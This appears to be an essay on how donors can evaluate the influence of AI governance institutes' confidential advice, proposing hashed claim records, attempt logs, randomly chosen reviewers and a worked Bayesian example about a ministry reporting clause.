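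New donors may be easier to impress. In an opinion article in Fortune (2026), Lewars describes how some people who suddenly become rich give to the first credible organisation with a good pitch. The article cites a survey by the Berlin think tank Future Matters in which 13 of 22 major donors could not tell whether AI governance work achieves anything. The 13 included four of the six donors who worked at leading AI companies.

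### What funders disclose about their judgements

Coefficient Giving invites proposals only for AI governance work that is likely to matter for global catastrophic risks. When it was called Open Philanthropy, it explained in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* that success stories help to inspire and inform its grants. One was the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. Such stories show that policy work can matter enormously, but they don't show how often it does.

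Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors and runs its own funds, asks about a grantee's strengths, weaknesses and track record. It also asks what would happen if it did not recommend the grant, since another funder might pay instead. This is different from asking whether the government would have made the same decision without the research. A project could depend on Longview's recommendation for funding and still have no effect on the government's decision.

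The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn on grants, publishes how much each of its panels would give. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* reports that the main panel recommended nothing for GovAI, while a panel focused on fairness recommended $318,000. For IAPS, the fairness panel recommended nothing and a panel focused on freedom recommended $538,000. The panels had different priorities, and a zero may mean only that a panel preferred to spend its money elsewhere. But the announcement gives no reasons for individual amounts, and three of the twelve panel members are anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell whether any claim of influence affected the result.

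Guides for donors often rely on what an organisation might achieve. Founders Pledge recommends the Effective Institutions Project partly for its "potential to affect the decisions of major actors in AI". Potential can be a good reason to fund a young organisation, but it becomes a weaker reason with each year that passes without results anyone can identify.

### Counting only public evidence

A funder could ignore any evidence that it cannot publish. Anyone could then check the claims behind a grant, small donors would know as much as large ones, and an institute would gain nothing by hinting at secret successes. Public evidence can also be strong. For example, wording in a law could be traced to the work of the best projects Lewars has assessed.

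Three Walton Family Foundation staff members defended this kind of evidence in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. The foundation had helped pay for a 2009 report on how American schools treat teachers as interchangeable. The education secretary, Arne Duncan, soon cited the report in a speech, and the foundation took this as "clear and objective evidence" of impact. The speech is clear evidence that Duncan used the report, but he may already have agreed with it. The foundation measured a later report's success partly by downloads, which Schmitt's co-author Steven Teles calls a vanity metric.

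A funder that demands public proof also rewards visible work over effective work. Suppose one institute publishes 100 proposals and influences five decisions, four of which leave public evidence. Another gives 100 private briefings and influences 20 decisions, only one of which leaves public evidence. The funder would conclude that the first institute had four times the second's influence, when it had only a quarter as much.

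Institutes would adapt by publishing advice that works better when given privately. They would also claim credit more often, which Future Matters warns can damage an organisation's most important relationships. These risks are a good reason to find some way to check private evidence, but they don't justify accepting it unchecked, because an institute that has influenced nobody can cite the same risks.

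### Trusting private briefings

A specialist funder can read a confidential memo, ask what happened next and perhaps call the official. It also works with the same institutes for years, so it can remember which ones exaggerated. Longview Philanthropy explains in *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* that it sends reports on its private funds only to their donors, which lets it support confidential and riskier projects. If it had to publish everything, some of that work would probably lose its funding.

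But the same secrecy also hides a funder's mistakes. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* offers the private fund's first report to people considering a donation of more than $100,000, though wealth does not make them better judges of policy work. Smaller donors have to rely on endorsements. For example, the research group Forethought tells them that Longview and Coefficient Giving have evaluated and endorsed Forethought.

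Endorsements from two funders may not be independent. In *Evaluation report*, written for the donor organisation Giving What We Can, Townsend (2023) reviewed one of Longview's funds and found that Longview and another funder had shared some of their internal reasoning. Sharing helps funders avoid paying for the same thing twice, but it also spreads their errors. If an institute told both funders the same flattering story, their agreement would add little evidence that the story was true.

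### Judging skill instead of wins

Teles and Schmitt (2011), in *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, argue that funders should evaluate advocates instead of particular acts of advocacy. They compare two large American campaigns with similar strategies. One ended in the 2010 health care reform, while the other, which sought to limit carbon emissions through tradable permits, never got a bill to the Senate floor. The difference may have been mainly "dumb luck", so a funder that judged the campaigns by their results could easily learn the wrong lesson.

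Teles and Schmitt would judge an organisation by whether it understands its opponents, attracts good people and changes course when its tactics stop working. They compare the evaluator to a foreign intelligence analyst, who draws on official statistics, trusted insiders and even known lies. They praise conservative foundations whose staff spent much of their time reading what their grantees wrote. This approach suits confidential work because a funder can judge whether a memo is accurate, clear and timely without knowing how the ministry used it.

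However, a judgement of skill can be as hard to check as a claim of influence. Teles and Schmitt consider an organisation's reputation among its peers the most important evidence, but acknowledge that competitors may be too harsh and friends too generous. A programme officer may also mistake agreement with their own views for good strategy. Skill also does not guarantee influence, since an institute could write excellent memos for ten years without anybody in government reading them.

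Teles and Schmitt say the Walton Family Foundation uses their approach, though its staff later argued in print for measurable goals. Evaluators who replied in the Stanford Social Innovation Review took a middle position, saying they help clients state their assumptions and later find out which were wrong. *Assessing Advocacy*, also in the Review, gives a checklist of nine conditions, such as good timing and effective champions, to support expert judgement.

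Funders can also use forecasts to test skill. Lewars asks grantees to agree on a few targets before they receive the money and to give each a probability. In 2025, a climate group gave itself a 25 per cent chance of protecting some energy funding, 60 per cent of keeping certain tax credits and 65 per cent of getting a permitting bill passed. If these outcomes were independent, its forecasts implied a 90 per cent chance of at least one success, so a single success would be very weak evidence of skill. But over many forecasts, a group whose 60 per cent predictions come true about 60 per cent of the time probably understands the politics.

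Such forecasts are about whether a bill will pass, but it might pass without the group's help. A funder should therefore ask for two probabilities, one with the group's work and one without it. Skill is a sensible basis for the next grant, because the grant pays for future work, but a claim to have changed a particular decision still needs evidence about that decision.

### A dated claim record

An institute can write a claim record when it gives advice, before it knows the result. The record should identify the decision, how the advice is meant to change it, what traces that change would leave, and the main rival explanations. People outside the institute should set the probabilities. This prevents the institute from later picking whichever part of the final rule happens to match its advice.

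The main drawback of monitoring plans is the time they take. Lewars thinks a grantee should need about half a day for one, but someone with experience inside an organisation replied that it usually takes longer, especially when several funders each want their own measures. Funders could agree on one form. Institutes could still game the record by making vague claims or predicting what a ministry already plans to do. Lewars looks more closely at any target that a grantee gives a 95 per cent chance of being met.

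A cryptographic hash can prove that a record is as old as the institute claims, without making the record public. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, using a common method such as SHA-256. The same file always produces the same hash, but changing one comma produces a completely different one. If the method is sound, nobody can in practice make a second file with the same hash.

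The institute publishes the hash where it cannot alter the publication date, such as in a newspaper or through an independent timestamping service. A reviewer who is later shown the record recalculates the hash. If the two hashes match, the record existed in exactly that form by that date. Before hashing the record, the institute should add a long random string to it, because an outsider could otherwise guess the contents of a short standard form by hashing every likely version.

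The institute can hash a false record as easily as a true one, so a match does not prove that the ministry received or used the memo. It also does not prove that the institute has revealed all its records. If three yes-or-no details of a rule are undecided, the institute could hash eight records, one for each possible rule, and later show only the one that turned out to be correct. If the institute had to publish its hashes in a single numbered list, a reviewer could ask for the other seven records. Each record could also contain the previous record's hash, so that nobody could remove one from the middle unnoticed. Hashes still cannot reveal failures that the institute never recorded.

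### A log of every attempt

Staff could record those failures in a log. For every briefing, memo or consultation response, they would enter the date, the audience, what they asked for and, later, what happened. GovAI reports "a growing number of requests for expert input" from companies and governments in 2025. With a log, it could report how many requests it received and how many led to an identifiable change.

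Logging 200 attempts a year would take about 33 hours at ten minutes an entry. The log would also be dangerous if it leaked, so staff might replace officials' names with codes.

An institute could inflate its success rate by changing what counts as an attempt. An institute with two successes and 18 failures could merge the failures into six "campaigns" and report two successes in eight attempts. To prevent this, staff should log each attempt before they know the result, and a reviewer should compare the log with their calendars. If the institute had left out a fifth of its meetings, a random sample of 15 meetings from the calendars would include at least one that was missing from the log 96 per cent of the time. If it had left out only a twentieth, the chance would fall to 54 per cent. The reviewer could also miss telephone calls, which might not appear in a calendar.

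Teles worries that an organisation's internal measurements turn into an audit when donors look at them. Staff who fear for their grant may stop attempting difficult work, or stop recording it. A funder could reduce this risk by seeing only the totals, leaving the entries to the reviewer, and agreeing in advance that most attempts may fail. Lewars suggests that one success in eight can be enough if both sides expected it.

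### An independent reviewer

A reviewer is not very independent if the institute or its main funder chooses them. Several funders could instead pay into a common fund, whose administrator would pick a reviewer at random from a list of qualified people and set the fee in advance. The institute could object to a reviewer because of a conflict of interest, but not because they might be critical. For classified evidence, the reviewer would need security clearance, like the assessors in the REF.

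Townsend's review of Longview gives some idea of the cost and difficulties. Giving What We Can spent about ten researcher-days on each organisation it reviewed, including planning. At an assumed $1,000 a day, that would be $10,000, which is little for an institute that spends $5 million a year but might double the cost of a single memo. It would be cheaper to check two of every ten claims, chosen at random after the institute has committed itself to all ten.

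Townsend read nearly the full case for several grants, but Longview had anonymised some important details and had shown him only one proposal that it considered thoroughly and did not fund. Giving What We Can had also started the fund, written its public communications, and been part of the same legal entity as Longview. Townsend discloses all of this and acknowledges that readers have to trust his judgement to a significant extent. He was reviewing how well Longview chooses grants, which is easier than assessing whether its grantees had influenced governments.

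A reviewer chosen by lot could still be afraid to offend donors, because most reviewers in a small field will want more work and the largest donors would still provide most of the common fund. The institute could also hand over many documents that support its claims and withhold those that don't, so the reviewer should choose which files to see.

### Asking officials and rivals

The reviewer also needs to hear from people outside the institute. Lewars finds it "surprisingly effective" to phone congressional staff and ask how influential a project was. These calls take little effort, but the reviewer would get fewer answers given out of politeness by asking every official the same open question before naming the institute. The reviewer should also question some officials whom the institute did not suggest, and count refusals.

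Officials may not have time to talk to a reviewer, and some will answer only if the reviewer promises not to quote them. An institute could also brief its friends in government before the reviewer calls. The reviewer can make that harder by contacting officials before telling the institute which ones were chosen.

Rival groups are the most likely to know who else was giving the same advice. The reviewer can tell them which decision is under review and ask what they recommended and when, without showing them the memo. Their dated records are more useful than their opinions, which may reflect competition or friendship. Two groups could still agree not to dispute each other's claims, so each should submit its records before it knows what the other is claiming.

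### A limited public statement

At the end, the reviewer should write a short public statement of what they saw, what they could not see, how sure they are and who paid for the review. The ministry may need to approve the wording, but it should not be able to change how confident the reviewer says they are.

An institute should have to publish the whole statement or none of it, because it may be tempted to quote only the most favourable sentence. Similarly, the MacArthur Foundation later gave a rosier account of its nuclear evaluation on its web page. The administrator should also announce each review when it begins. Otherwise, an institute could commission five reviews and mention only the favourable one.

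Parts of this system already exist, but the complete version is only a proposal:

| Safeguard | Already in use | Still a proposal for AI governance |
|---|---|---|
| Dated claim record | Lewars and the Walton Family Foundation agree targets with grantees in advance | Adding expected traces, rival explanations and a public hash |
| Attempt log | Lewars keeps missed targets in the yearly results | Recording every private attempt |
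| Independent reviewer | REF panels assess confidential cases | Drawing reviewers by lot and paying them from a common fund |
| Structured testimony | Officials write statements for REF case studies | Asking officials open questions before naming the institute |
| Comment from rivals | Some evaluators interview other groups in the field | Comparing rivals' sealed records |
| Limited public statement | Financial auditors describe the scope of their work | Publishing a probability of influence, with what the reviewer could not see |

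In its *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund reserves the right to share applications with other funders who want to evaluate the work retroactively. An application is a dated account of what a group hoped to achieve, so it could serve as a rough record of the group's claims.

### A completed record for the memo

Suppose the institute with the confidential memo on reporting thresholds had used this system. Its memo proposed that the ministry add together all the training of one AI model over 12 months, so that developers could not avoid reporting by splitting a large run into small ones. Two outside forecasters supplied the probabilities in this record:

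| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Advice | Confidential memo, sent on 1 March |
| Record | Number 14, written on 2 March, with its hash published that day |
| Claim | The memo will lead the ministry to include the 12-month clause in its rule |
| Without the memo | The ministry will probably treat each training run separately |
| Chance of the clause | 5% without the memo, 10% with it |
| First expected trace | The ministry received the memo before drafting the clause (probability 0.95 if the claim is true, 0.60 if it is false) |
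| Second expected trace | The first draft with the clause repeats the memo's worked example (0.40 if true, 0.05 if false) |
| Third expected trace | An official, asked where the clause came from, names the memo (0.30 if true, 0.03 if false) |
| Rival explanations | Ministry staff thought of it, another country already had it, or another group proposed it |
| What would refute the claim | A rule without the clause, or a draft of the clause older than the memo |

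In November, the ministry adopts a rule with the clause. The memo was expected to raise the chance of the clause from 5 to 10 per cent, so the probability that it made the difference starts at 50 per cent. The reviewer sees the ministry's record of receiving the memo in time. The ministry refuses to show its drafts, but the reviewer treats this refusal as equally likely whether or not the claim is true. One official, asked an open question, names the memo. The likelihoods used for that answer already assume that the memo arrived in time, so the reviewer can multiply the likelihood ratios, and the probability of the claim rises to 94 per cent.

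Then a second institute opens its own sealed record, which shows that it sent the ministry the same proposal in February. The reviewer now thinks the clause had a 10 per cent chance of appearing without the first institute's memo and a 15 per cent chance with it. Because an official could easily confuse the two memos, the reviewer also raises the probability that an official would credit the first memo by mistake from 0.03 to 0.15. The reviewer's belief that the first memo led to the clause falls to 61 per cent. It would be 24 per cent if the memo added only one percentage point to the clause's chance of appearing, and 76 per cent if it added ten.

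With the permission of the ministry and the second institute, the first institute may publish this statement:

> "We gave the ministry confidential advice on its reporting threshold. An independent reviewer, paid from a common fund, saw proof that the advice arrived in time and interviewed one official, but could not see the drafts. The reviewer estimates a roughly 60 per cent chance that our advice led to the 12-month clause, with a plausible range of 25 to 75 per cent. Another organisation had made the same proposal earlier."

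The institute may not write that its memo led to the reporting rule, because its record concerned one clause and the reviewer never examined whether the ministry would have adopted a threshold without the memo. If the ministry refused permission for the statement, the institute could show the statement privately to a funder the ministry approved, but could not use it to raise money from the public.
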